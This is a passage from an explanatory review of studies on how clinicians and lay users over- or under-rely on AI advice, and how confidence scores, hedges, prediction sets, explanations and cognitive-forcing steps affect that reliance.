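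Dratsch and colleagues also didn't have the radiologists read any mammograms without the AI, so some of the 12 cases may simply have been harder. But the wrong advice evidently had some effect, because inexperienced radiologists were more likely than the other two groups to follow a suggested category that was too high.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without an AI that sometimes marked an aneurysm where there was none. On scans with these false alarms, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

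Experience may protect people less when the AI misses something than when it raises a false alarm, because a false alarm at least gives them something to check. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten readers in Britain's breast-screening service. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers detected a median of 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

### Dermatologists who kept their own view

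Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found mostly underreliance. They asked 223 dermatologists, with an average of 15.5 years' experience, to rate 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). The dermatologists first rated each lesion without the AI, then saw its rating and could change their own. The researchers told them the AI was 80% accurate. It was wrong on five of the 24 images.

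To measure how far people moved, the researchers used the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final rating − first rating) / (AI's rating − first rating)

A dermatologist who starts at 30, sees an AI rating of 80 and moves to 35 has moved 5 of the 50 points toward the AI's rating. That is a weight of 0.1, about the average in the experiment. The weight was reliably higher for correct advice than for wrong advice, but both averages round to 0.1.

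When a dermatologist's first answer was wrong and the AI was right, the dermatologist switched to the right answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When the first answer was right and the AI was wrong, the dermatologist kept the right answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%). Overall accuracy rose from 63.9% to 64.9%, although following every AI suggestion would have raised it to 79%.

The scoring makes the dermatologists look somewhat more stubborn than they were. Küper and colleagues counted any rating from 41 to 60 as wrong, so a dermatologist who moved from 20 to 50 after correct advice was still marked wrong, despite having taken the advice seriously.

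These results also show why a comparison without AI matters. After seeing the advice, the dermatologists were right in 70% of cases where the AI was right and 44% where it was wrong, a gap of 26 points. But before seeing it, they had been right in 67% and 51% of the same cases, so most of the gap already existed. The wrong advice lowered their accuracy by only seven points. Part of the much larger gap among the radiologists could also have existed before they saw any advice.

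More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI only slightly less, so long experience doesn't easily explain why the dermatologists resisted advice. Those with five years' experience or less gained 0.7 points from the AI and the others gained 1.1, but the difference was not reliable.

Differences between the two experiments may matter more. The dermatologists committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, and they knew that the AI made mistakes. The AI's first ten suggestions to the radiologists were all correct. The radiologists also had to choose between neighbouring grades, where a wrong suggestion may look reasonable, whereas the dermatologists were deciding between benign and malignant. Neither experiment varied these features, so their separate effects are unknown.

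Dermatologists who trusted the AI more accepted more of its correct advice, but they also gave up more of their own correct answers. Trust changed how much they relied on the AI but didn't make them better at choosing when to rely on it.

### Autism referrals and throat biopsies

In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 21 clinicians and trainees to decide whether children needed an autism evaluation. Each reviewed four real case files, two of them with software that underlined relevant behaviours and suggested a diagnosis. Participants were right in 57% of cases with the software and 67% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They tended to be more confident with the software, and were about as confident when its suggestion was wrong as when it was right.

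When the software was wrong, people still in training got none of four decisions right (0%), and fully trained clinicians got four of six right (67%). With so few decisions, this difference is weak evidence that expertise helped. If training made no difference and the decisions were independent, the trainees would still have got all four wrong about one time in 14. One of the two files with a wrong suggestion also contained a sentence saying that the child had autism, which the researchers had failed to remove.

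The fully trained clinicians were right in nine of the 16 cases (56%) where the software was right. Leroy and colleagues interpret the trained group's results as healthy scepticism that may sometimes go too far. The sample is too small to show this, since one different decision would have reduced the 67% to 50%.

*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), a study of cancer diagnosis, is more informative because the same people worked with and without an AI that displayed its confidence. Eight pathologists examined 115 throat biopsies twice, at least two weeks apart. In the round with AI, they saw its diagnosis, a confidence score as a percentage, a label of high or low confidence, and a heatmap. The score measured the gap between the AI's two most probable diagnoses, so a low score meant that the second was almost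 as probable as the first.

The AI helped overall. In 312 assessments of slides with invasive cancer, the pathologists missed the cancer about 54 times without the AI and 35 times with it. The AI had also missed the cancer in 19 of those 35 assessments. These 19 involved only six slides, all of which the display had marked as low confidence. A pathologist who had found the cancer when working alone then missed it with the AI in just five readings.

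The least experienced of these pathologists made the most serious errors, accepting diagnoses of mild abnormality or healthy tissue. A head and neck specialist who followed the AI chose severe precancer, which is closer to the truth. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues conclude that less experienced pathologists ignored the low-confidence label. But five readings are weak evidence, and since nobody saw the diagnoses without the label, we can't tell from the study how many more mistakes people would have followed without it.

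The pathologists also rejected good advice, and they evidently did not just follow the confidence scores. In 15 readings, the AI correctly identified cancer, usually with high confidence, but the pathologist diagnosed severe precancer. When the AI mistook severe precancer for cancer on three slides, the pathologists corrected it, although two of the three diagnoses had high confidence scores.

These studies suggest that beginners are more likely to follow wrong advice, but that the task and the way advice is presented can matter as much as experience. Knowing about AI is also not enough to protect people from wrong advice. In a trial Sánchez reports, 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, yet those who received suggestions containing deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. Because every physician had taken the course, the trial couldn't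 test whether it helped. In another experiment Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice did similar harm whether physicians thought it came from an AI or a human expert, so some of this overreliance may have little to do with AI.

### When a formula does the overriding

Good confidence scores might stop experienced doctors from rejecting useful advice. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025) appears to support this. It reports that a framework built around confidence scores reduced the rate at which clinicians overrode AI diagnoses from 88% to 33%. For diagnoses with at least 90% confidence, the rate was 1.7%.

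In fact, no clinician overrode anything. The researchers took 6,689 old hospital cases, had the language model Qwen 2.5 generate a diagnosis for each, and used a formula to decide whether to count it as overridden:

score = w_c × confidence + w_s × similarity + w_l × length

Confidence was the model's own rating, rescaled to between 0.5 and 1. Similarity measured how closely the wording of the model's diagnosis matched the one doctors had recorded. Length was 1 for a diagnosis of 30 to 100 characters and 0.7 otherwise. If the weighted score fell below a threshold, the diagnosis counted as overridden. The weights and threshold depended on the model's own assessment of how clear its explanation was.

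At the middle level of clarity, the weights were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the threshold was 0.65. Suppose a diagnosis has a confidence of 0.95, a suitable length and a similarity of only 0.1, the lowest that the researchers allowed. Its score is

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.70

The formula can accept a diagnosis that bears almost no resemblance to the doctors' diagnosis. Confidence made up most of the score, so the finding that confident diagnoses had fewer overrides largely follows from the formula. The overall override rate fell from 88% to 33% after repeated adjustments to the parameters and the model. Yu and colleagues could have reduced it to zero by setting the threshold to zero, without improving any diagnosis. In this form, the formula also couldn't advise a doctor on a new patient, because it needs the doctor's diagnosis to calculate similarity. The researchers describe the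 work as a proof of concept and plan to compare its results with physicians' real decisions.

Even if real doctors had made the overrides, a lower override rate could just mean that they accepted more errors. To check this, researchers would need to know which recommendations were wrong.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who screened calls about possible child abuse or neglect. A statistical tool gave each case a risk score, and the screeners decided whether the county should investigate. For a time, the tool miscalculated some of its inputs, so the screeners saw scores that were too high or too low.

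The screeners' decisions changed when the county introduced the tool, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. This is older evidence about a simpler system than today's chatbots, and nobody assigned the errors at random. But it comes from real decisions with serious consequences, and it shows that experienced staff can sometimes notice a bad score. The screeners could compare the score with information about the family and the call, just as the loan officer can check the AI's advice against the bakery's file.

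### Judging one's own skill

To choose between their own answer and an AI's, people need to estimate how likely each is to be right. Suppose a loan officer is right in 60% of a group of cases and the AI in 75%. If she believes she is right in 80% of them, she will keep her own answers, even though always following the AI would raise her accuracy by 15 percentage points. Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score for the AI couldn't correct this, because she is overestimating her own accuracy.

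*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) examined how misjudging one's own performance affects reliance on AI advice. In the experiment, 249 people answered logic questions with advice from an AI. Participants who overestimated their own performance tended to rely on the AI too little. People who overestimate themselves are often also less skilled, so the difference may not be due entirely to self-confidence. A tutorial helped these participants judge themselves more accurately and use the advice better, but it may have made reliance less appropriate among people who had underestimated themselves.

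The inexperienced radiologists had the opposite problem. Diagnostic Imaging reports that they gave their own skill a median rating of two out of ten and the AI's accuracy a median rating of nine. Someone with those beliefs would see little reason to overrule the AI. Telling such a beginner to be more humble would make matters worse, while telling the dermatologists to trust their own judgement might have made them miss even more correct answers.

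### Wrong answers instead of "I don't know"

When neither the user nor the AI is likely to be right, it may be best not to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI makes people less willing to decline. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a football team's uniform, and could always decline to answer.

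The researchers chose questions that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong, and they didn't alter its answers. One question asked what vehicle a character called Monica drives in an Italian comedy. The model's answer was a 2007 Fiat 500, with the explanation that the car reflected her practical nature. She actually drives a Toyota Aygo.

In the first four experiments, participants with access to the AI could choose whether to consult it on each question. In the fifth, its answer appeared automatically. In the last three experiments, the researchers also randomly assigned some participants to earn 10 cents for a right answer, lose 10 cents for a wrong one and receive nothing for declining. The table uses the researchers' labels for the first two experiments, 1a and 1b, for which they did not report accuracy. "Declined" includes blank and meaningless responses.

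| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (automatic advice) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 (automatic advice) | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

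Access to the AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers. Participants with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so it also led some of them to give wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. When participants weren't paid for accuracy, those with the AI were right 9.2% of the time on average, compared with 27.5% for those without it.

Marcoccia and colleagues measured confidence only in experiment 2. Among people who weren't paid for accuracy, those working alone had an average confidence of 29.6 out of 100 and were right 28% of the time, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. Those with the AI had an average confidence of 75.9 but were right 10% of the time. When paid for accuracy, people with the AI were almost as confident, averaging 73.5.

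Paying people for accuracy helped only partly. In experiment 3, it reduced the average number of times they consulted the AI from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six. In experiment 4, people couldn't avoid seeing the advice, but payment still doubled their accuracy from 7% to 14%, so they must have rejected more of it. The researchers didn't record whether people looked up answers elsewhere, and some may have. But payment made no difference to accuracy among people without the AI in either experiment, which suggests that looking up answers was uncommon.

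These results fit the earlier maze experiments, in which a larger reward reduced overreliance. They also fit research cited by Marcoccia and colleagues, which shows that people who are accountable for accuracy rely less on automated aids. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to decline, but found no evidence of this. Payment increased declining by a few points with or without the AI, although the increase was not always statistically reliable.

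Even with payment, people answered far too often. Under this scheme, an answer is worth giving only if it has more than a 50% chance of being right. In experiment 3, paid participants with the AI gave right answers to 16% of questions and wrong ones to 76%. Over six questions, their average result was

6 × 10 × (0.16 − 0.76) = −36 cents

For people without the AI, the corresponding loss was about 3 cents. The stakes were small, and larger ones might have changed behaviour more.

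People who followed the advice may have been delegating sensibly. Marcoccia and colleagues rule this out because the advice was usually wrong, but participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail. Newer models answered most of the six questions correctly at least some of the time, and someone used to good answers from chatbots could reasonably have expected the same here. A person who believes that an answer is 76% likely to be right should give it, even with money at stake. Her mistake is in the belief, which a warning that the model was poor at such questions might have corrected. The experiments don't show whether advice that was usually right would reduce "I don't know" answers as much.

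None of these experiments displayed a confidence score. The radiologists apparently didn't see one either, since in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch suggests displaying confidence levels as a possible safeguard. A plausible answer is enough to cause overreliance, though a score can add to it. If the bank removed "92% confident" from the loan officer's screen and left only "Refuse", she might still follow a wrong recommendation.

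## Ways of displaying uncertainty that might reduce overreliance

The bank could show uncertainty in another form instead of just hiding the confidence score. The screen might express it in words, mark the doubtful parts of an answer, list several possible answers or explain why the software is unsure. A useful display would help the user correct more of the software's errors without making her reject much good advice.

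### Expressing doubt in words

Small changes in wording can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after reading different opening phrases:

| Opening phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
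| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, so each probably comes from only 25 responses, and the smaller differences mean little. But "I'm not sure" almost eliminated reliance, which would be a drawback if many of the answers were right.

People are less likely to dismiss hedged answers when they can read supporting text and check it. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI, while the others saw answers from a fictional search assistant. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023, and they were correct on four of the eight questions. Everyone could search the web.

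One of the AI groups saw no hedges. In another, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In the last, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so the hedges were unrelated to whether the answers were right.

Accuracy was 63.9% when the assistant didn't hedge and 72.8% when it hedged in the first person. Impersonal hedges produced 67.9%, which was not reliably better than no hedges. People without AI scored 74.2%, more than any group with AI, largely because the assistant was wrong half the time. The next table comes from an exploratory analysis. Because there were only two possible answers, its last two columns are agreement with correct advice and error recovery.

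| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI, no hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 48.0% |

(For the group without AI, the columns show accuracy on the same questions.)

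Impersonal hedges seem to have affected only the answers that carried them. People who saw first-person hedges were also better at rejecting wrong answers without a hedge. The hedges may have made them warier of the assistant in general, and their comments offer a possible reason. When asked why the assistant expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group mentioned limitations of the AI itself, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed hard questions or conflicting sources. The estimates in the table come from separate statistical models, so comparing the effects of the two kinds of hedge is only suggestive.

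First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the assistant. Average willingness on a five-point scale was 2.91 with first-person hedges, 3.25 with no hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones. One participant called the assistant "very non-committal". A company competing for users therefore has a reason to avoid the wording that reduced overreliance most.

### The hedges that models produce

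In real use, a hedge helps only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on correct ones. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews research showing that language models hedge too little and use hedging words inconsistently. In one cited study, models were less likely to explain a probability when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious, which is when a careful explanation would matter most.

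*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured how well models' spontaneous hedges indicate wrong answers. The models it tested hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. A hedge was therefore a reason for some extra suspicion, but hedging distinguished wrong answers from right ones only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56, where 0.5 is chance).

The problem was clearest when questions lacked context. If someone asks for "the limit on a small-business loan" without naming a country or lender, a model has to guess which one they mean. Models answered such questions wrongly 52.0% of the time, but they hedged those wrong answers only about as often as wrong answers to complete questions. They stated their assumption or pointed out the missing context before answering in just 27 of 471 attempts. A sentence such as "I am assuming you mean a British bank" would be more useful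 than a general hedge, because the reader could correct the assumption immediately.

### Marking the doubtful parts of an answer

A hedge or score for a whole answer doesn't show the loan officer which claim to check. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more specific displays would help. They asked 192 Americans, nearly all with a university degree and none with a medical job, eight yes-or-no medical questions. GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, had written the answers in advance, and four of the eight were wrong. Participants could open the links in an answer or search the web from the same screen.

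The researchers divided participants equally among four displays. The first showed no uncertainty. The second had a bar showing the model's self-reported confidence in the whole answer as a single percentage. The third showed the answer as a diagram of a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The fourth shaded individual words in red, with darker shades for greater uncertainty, and let users hide the shading below a level they chose.

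The shading came from token probabilities. For a word made of several tokens, the researchers averaged the logarithms of the probabilities and calculated

uncertainty = 1 − e^(average log probability)

If a word had three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, its uncertainty would be about 26%.

| Display | Agreement with correct advice | Error recovery | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
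|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 82.0% | 52.8% | 4.25 |
| One percentage | 76.8% | 43.7% | 4.09 |
| Percentage for each argument | 81.6% | 49.4% | 3.96 |
| Shaded words | 88.1% | 41.7% | 4.16 |

None of the displays reliably changed overall accuracy, which ranged from 61.7% to 65.7% and was highest with no uncertainty shown. Shaded words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, and the table suggests that agreement rose for both right and wrong answers. The size of the fall in error recovery is uncertain because other estimates in the same paper are roughly half as large. The researchers found no reliable evidence that any display changed how well people distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

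One possible reason that marking uncertain words made people agree more is that the unshaded words looked safe. But a model can assign high probability to the wording of a false sentence. Some participants found the shading helpful for deciding what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

The diagram of arguments, by contrast, led people to check outside sources less. Those who saw it opened links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for those who saw no uncertainty, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They also reported basing more of their answers on the AI, although they didn't agree with it more often. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people inspected the diagram instead of outside sources. The figures for links are doubtful, because another analysis in the paper gives 11.8% for right answers and 20.4% for wrong ones, both below the reported average.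 Participants with the diagram still searched more when the AI was wrong, so it didn't entirely stop them from noticing problems.

Participants checked answers less with the diagram but were about as accurate as without it. The questions were hard enough that checking didn't always help. One participant reported checking answers carefully and being very confident, but got only half of them right.

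The experiment can't isolate the effect of detail because the displays also differed in format and in how the researchers obtained the uncertainty. Nobody calibrated the numbers. Well-calibrated marks on individual claims might work better than uncalibrated shading on words.

Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) began *U-Lens* by asking 12 regular users of language models to highlight anything doubtful in three long answers and explain why. Participants doubted single dates, whole paragraphs and the relations between sentences. One noticed that an answer described an object as already observed in 1054 but first detected in 1968. Each date might look plausible alone, so shading individual words could miss the contradiction. Participants also said they sometimes couldn't tell whether they were uncertain about a passage, or how much of it to highlight.

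U-Lens groups doubtful material into a ranked list of things to inspect, with context for judging each item and options for handling it. In a trial, 18 people used both U-Lens and a display of ordinary confidence cues to check long answers with a limited budget for verification. With U-Lens, they checked more efficiently, directed their effort better and found the work less demanding. This is promising for readers who have already decided to check. But the participants' task was to verify the answers, so the trial doesn't show whether U-Lens would lead a busy loan officer to start checking.

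### Sets of possible answers

Software can also show uncertainty by giving more than one answer. A doctor who sees "B or D" knows that the system hasn't narrowed the diagnosis to one disease, and which alternatives to consider. The usual method for choosing how many answers to include is conformal prediction, which works with any classifier that scores the possible answers.

Suppose the bank's software sorts loans into risk grades A, B, C and D, and the bank wants its sets to contain the right grade 80% of the time. The developers take nine past files with known grades that they didn't use in training. For each file, they calculate

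score = 1 − the probability the model gave to the correct grade

A high score means that the model gave the correct grade a low probability. Suppose the nine scores, in order, are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. With n files and an allowed error rate of α, the developers use the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as their threshold. Here n is 9 and α is 0.2, so the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8 and the threshold is the eighth score, 0.70. For each new file, the software lists every grade with a score of at most 0.70, that is, every grade with a probability of at least 30%.

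If the model gives the bakery 8% for A, 45% for B, 38% for C and 9% for D, the officer sees "B or C". For a café with 85% for B, the officer sees only "B". If a file had about 25% for every grade, this simple version would list nothing, even though the model is highly unsure. Developers can use other scoring rules to reduce such problems.

The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new file comes from the same source as the nine old ones, the score of its correct grade is equally likely to take any of the ten positions when all ten scores are in order. The set leaves out the correct grade only if that score comes ninth or tenth, which has a probability of 20%. In general, if C(x) is the set for case x and y is the correct answer,

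P(y is in C(x)) ≥ 1 − α

This holds however bad the model is, although a bad model will need larger sets. The only assumption is exchangeability, meaning that the old and new cases were equally likely to arrive in any order. A recession could break this assumption, and so could the lack of outcomes for refused applicants in the bank's records.

*Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) says that a 95% prediction set containing diseases B and D means that the disease is one of the two "with 95% probability". The actual guarantee is weaker because it is an average over cases. As with a calibrated score, results can be worse for new businesses than for established customers even when the average is correct. Coverage may also be lower for cases with large sets, where a user most needs help.

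The average is also taken across all the sets of calibration files that the developers might have drawn. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that doctors may gain a false sense of safety, because a hospital uses only one such set of cases and its size matters a great deal. In the loan example, coverage would average 80% across many sets of nine files, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. With 999 files, the standard deviation would be about 1.3 points.

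A set can also contain the right answer but be so large that it is almost useless. In *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), whose method also limits the harm from treatment decisions, sets for images of retinal disease contained 4.4 of the five possible labels on average. How much a set's size matters depends on the user. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulated an expert who always recognises the right answer if it is in the set and a guesser who picks from the set at random. If sets of three answers included the right one 95% of the time, the expert would be right 95% of the time and the guesser about 32%.

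In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested prediction sets on 450 people. Participants named objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, identified emotions in online comments, or decided what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. On each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw the model's top three answers and 50 saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the two kinds of set to contain the right answer about equally often. They told participants how often that was, and gave the correct answer after every trial.

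People were more accurate with conformal sets than with three answers on all three tasks, and more accurate than people working alone. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with three answers. Much of the advantage came from cases where the conformal set contained a single answer. With a less efficient method that produced larger sets, accuracy on the emotion task fell to 56.9%.

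These results don't show that sets reduce overreliance. No group saw just the model's best answer, which is what the loan officer sees now. On the emotion task, that answer was right 67.2% of the time, so people would have done better by copying it than they did with any set. The researchers hid the order of the answers within a set, so participants couldn't tell which was the model's best answer when a set contained several.

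Participants chose an answer from the conformal set about as often as it contained the right one, for example 92% of the time on the emotion task. This match could reflect good judgement about when to rely on the set, but it would also occur if people had ignored the set at random in 8% of cases. Cresswell and colleagues don't report how often people found the right answer when the set omitted it. On photographs of objects that the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries, people shown the sets tended to do worse than people working alone.

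*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) warns against using a single experiment to choose a coverage level or method for everyone, and argues that researchers still know little about how people use prediction sets. The loan officer's current software also has only two possible answers, so a set containing both would amount to no recommendation.

### Explaining why the software is unsure

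Sets show that several answers are possible but not why. *Show me the evidence* tested explanations of uncertainty on 208 people who judged an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. Every participant saw the AI's verdict and how certain it was, as a percentage, and could open two evidence documents on the same screen. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of what made the AI more or less certain. The third group instead read a sentence repeating the verdict and percentage. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

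| Explanation | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |

The differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance. The explanations didn't reliably change confidence or trust either, and the two kinds didn't differ in how often participants said they used them. People in all three groups followed high-certainty verdicts more than low-certainty ones.

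One reason may be that the explanations of uncertainty were confusing. For a claim that a windmill could never generate the energy used to build it, the AI's verdict was "False", with 31% certainty. The explanation attributed greater certainty to a headline denying that a professor had said this, and lower certainty to a fragment of the same headline that repeated words from the claim. The percentage was also confusing because the researchers based it on entropy, a measure of how evenly the model divided its probability between "true" and "false". If 0% meant an even split and 100% meant complete certainty, 31% would correspond to a probability of about 81% that the verdict was right.

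Participants relied more on the evidence. They reported using it in 67.8% of decisions, and only three people never opened any of it. Of the people given no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups given one. As with the diagram of arguments, people seem to have checked less because they had a readable summary, but here they could see the evidence without leaving the page. People given an explanation were still far more likely to use a correct verdict than a wrong one.

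The experiment measured whether people rejected wrong verdicts but not whether they could replace them with right ones. Its designers had changed the task after early testers concentrated on the evidence and ignored the AI. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis, reprints the study as a chapter, so the thesis isn't independent confirmation.

Explanations might still add something to a numerical score. In *Why not both?*, Papantonis and Belle (2025) tested this on 112 people with an updated version of the census task, in which participants guessed whether someone earned more than $100,000. One group saw only the model's prediction. A second also saw its confidence, and a third saw the prediction, its confidence and its success rate for each income group. The last group saw all of this plus SHAP charts.

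The charts greatly improved people's understanding of the model. When asked which factor had most influenced a particular prediction, 64.3% of those who had seen charts answered correctly, and nobody in the other groups did. People who saw charts were also better at guessing the model's prediction for a new person. However, they made no more accurate decisions than people who saw only the scores, and were no better at spotting the model's errors. Only two questions tested error-spotting, so the test could have missed a modest improvement. When both the person and the model were confident, seeing the model's advice slightly reduced accuracy in the group with charts, which Papantonis and Belle interpret as mild overreliance.

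Their results for success rates show that an accurate number can mislead people. The researchers displayed recall, the share of people in each income group whom the model classified correctly. Recall was 91% for lower earners and much lower for higher earners. When participants were unsure and the model was confident, those who saw these rates switched to the model's prediction in 89% of trials when it was "less than $100,000" and in 41% when it was "more than $100,000". When participants saw only the model's confidence, the figures were 60% and 57%.

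But a user deciding whether to accept a prediction needs to know how often predictions of that kind are right. If the model correctly classified 91 of 100 lower earners and 59 of 100 higher earners, its accuracy would be 75%, as in the experiment. It would predict "more than $100,000" for 59 higher earners and 9 lower earners, so 87% of those predictions would be right. It would predict "less" for 91 lower earners and 41 higher earners, so only 69% of those would be right. If these rates held for the cases in the experiment, participants became more willing to accept the less reliable prediction. The results fit this account, since participants who changed their answers ended up right 58% of the time when shown the success rates and 67% when shown confidence alone.

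### The cost of caution when the AI is usually right

The best evidence for helping people reach the right answer when the AI is wrong is for first-person hedges, but it comes from one experiment with four wrong answers. Conformal sets improved accuracy, but nobody has shown that they help people when the set leaves out the right answer. Marking parts of an answer mainly changed how often people agreed with the AI, how much they checked its answers and how confident they were in themselves. Adding explanations to a score improved people's understanding but not their decisions, and explanations of uncertainty had no reliable effect on reliance.

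Even the evidence for hedges comes from an AI that was wrong half the time, which favours anything that makes people more cautious. The bank's software is right on 80% of files. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, a first-person hedge reduced agreement with a correct answer by 3.0 points and raised error recovery by 8.4 points, compared with unhedged answers in the same group. If the officer responded in the same way, hedging recommendations at random would change her accuracy on them by

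0.8 × (−3.0) + 0.2 × 8.4 ≈ −0.7 points

The corresponding loss for impersonal hedges would be 6.3 points. By the same arithmetic, a first-person hedge helps only if the recommendation has more than about a 26% chance of being wrong. For an impersonal hedge, that threshold is about 43%.

Suppose the software hedged 24.7% of its wrong recommendations and 11.1% of its right ones, as the models in *Wrong with Confidence* did. About 36% of its hedged recommendations would then be wrong. First-person hedges would help the officer slightly, while impersonal ones would make her less accurate. In either case, about three quarters of the software's wrong recommendations would have no hedge.

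## Procedures that make users think or hold the advice back

Hedges, shading and prediction sets all let the loan officer accept the recommendation at once. The bank could instead change the procedure by making her decide before seeing the recommendation, showing her the file before the recommendation, or withholding the recommendation when the software's confidence is low.

### Making people think before they accept

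Cognitive forcing means adding a step that interrupts a quick judgement at the moment of decision. Doctors used such steps long before AI advice was common. Examples are a checklist, a pause before a diagnosis and a rule that the doctor must exclude one alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*.

In one experiment, 199 people tried to make meals healthier. They looked at a photograph of each meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from about ten options, then picked a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested both choices and explained them with figures for carbohydrate and flavour. For a quarter of the meals, it suggested replacing an ingredient that was not the main source of carbohydrate.

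Some participants saw the advice and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the advice. The table combines these three forcing designs because their results didn't differ reliably.

| Choice of ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
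| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Requiring participants to stop and think raised their rate of recovery from the AI's errors from 8% to 27%. People without AI still did far better on the same meals, so wrong advice continued to mislead many participants despite this requirement.

Overall accuracy barely changed. The accuracy formula suggests why, though only roughly, because the inputs are rounded averages. Without forcing, people were right on 56% of all meals and 8% of those where the AI was wrong, so they must have been right on about 72% of those where it was correct. With forcing, the same calculation gives 67%. Forcing therefore gained about 5 points from corrected errors (0.25 × 19) and lost about 4 points from rejected good advice (0.75 × 5).

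Buçinca and colleagues report that people liked the most effective designs least, but their data only partly support this. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), and those who trusted and liked a system less tended to do better when it was wrong. Average trust and willingness to use the system were only slightly lower with forcing, and neither difference was statistically significant.

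The benefit was also uneven. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking, the forcing designs raised the share who got both choices right when the AI was wrong from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. On the easier measure, finding the right ingredient, the two groups gained 21 and 17 percentage points, so the difference between them is less clear. The group that gained more also trusted and liked the forcing designs less. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites research that found a similar pattern for a design that gives people an explanation but no recommendation.

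### Steps that ask for more thought

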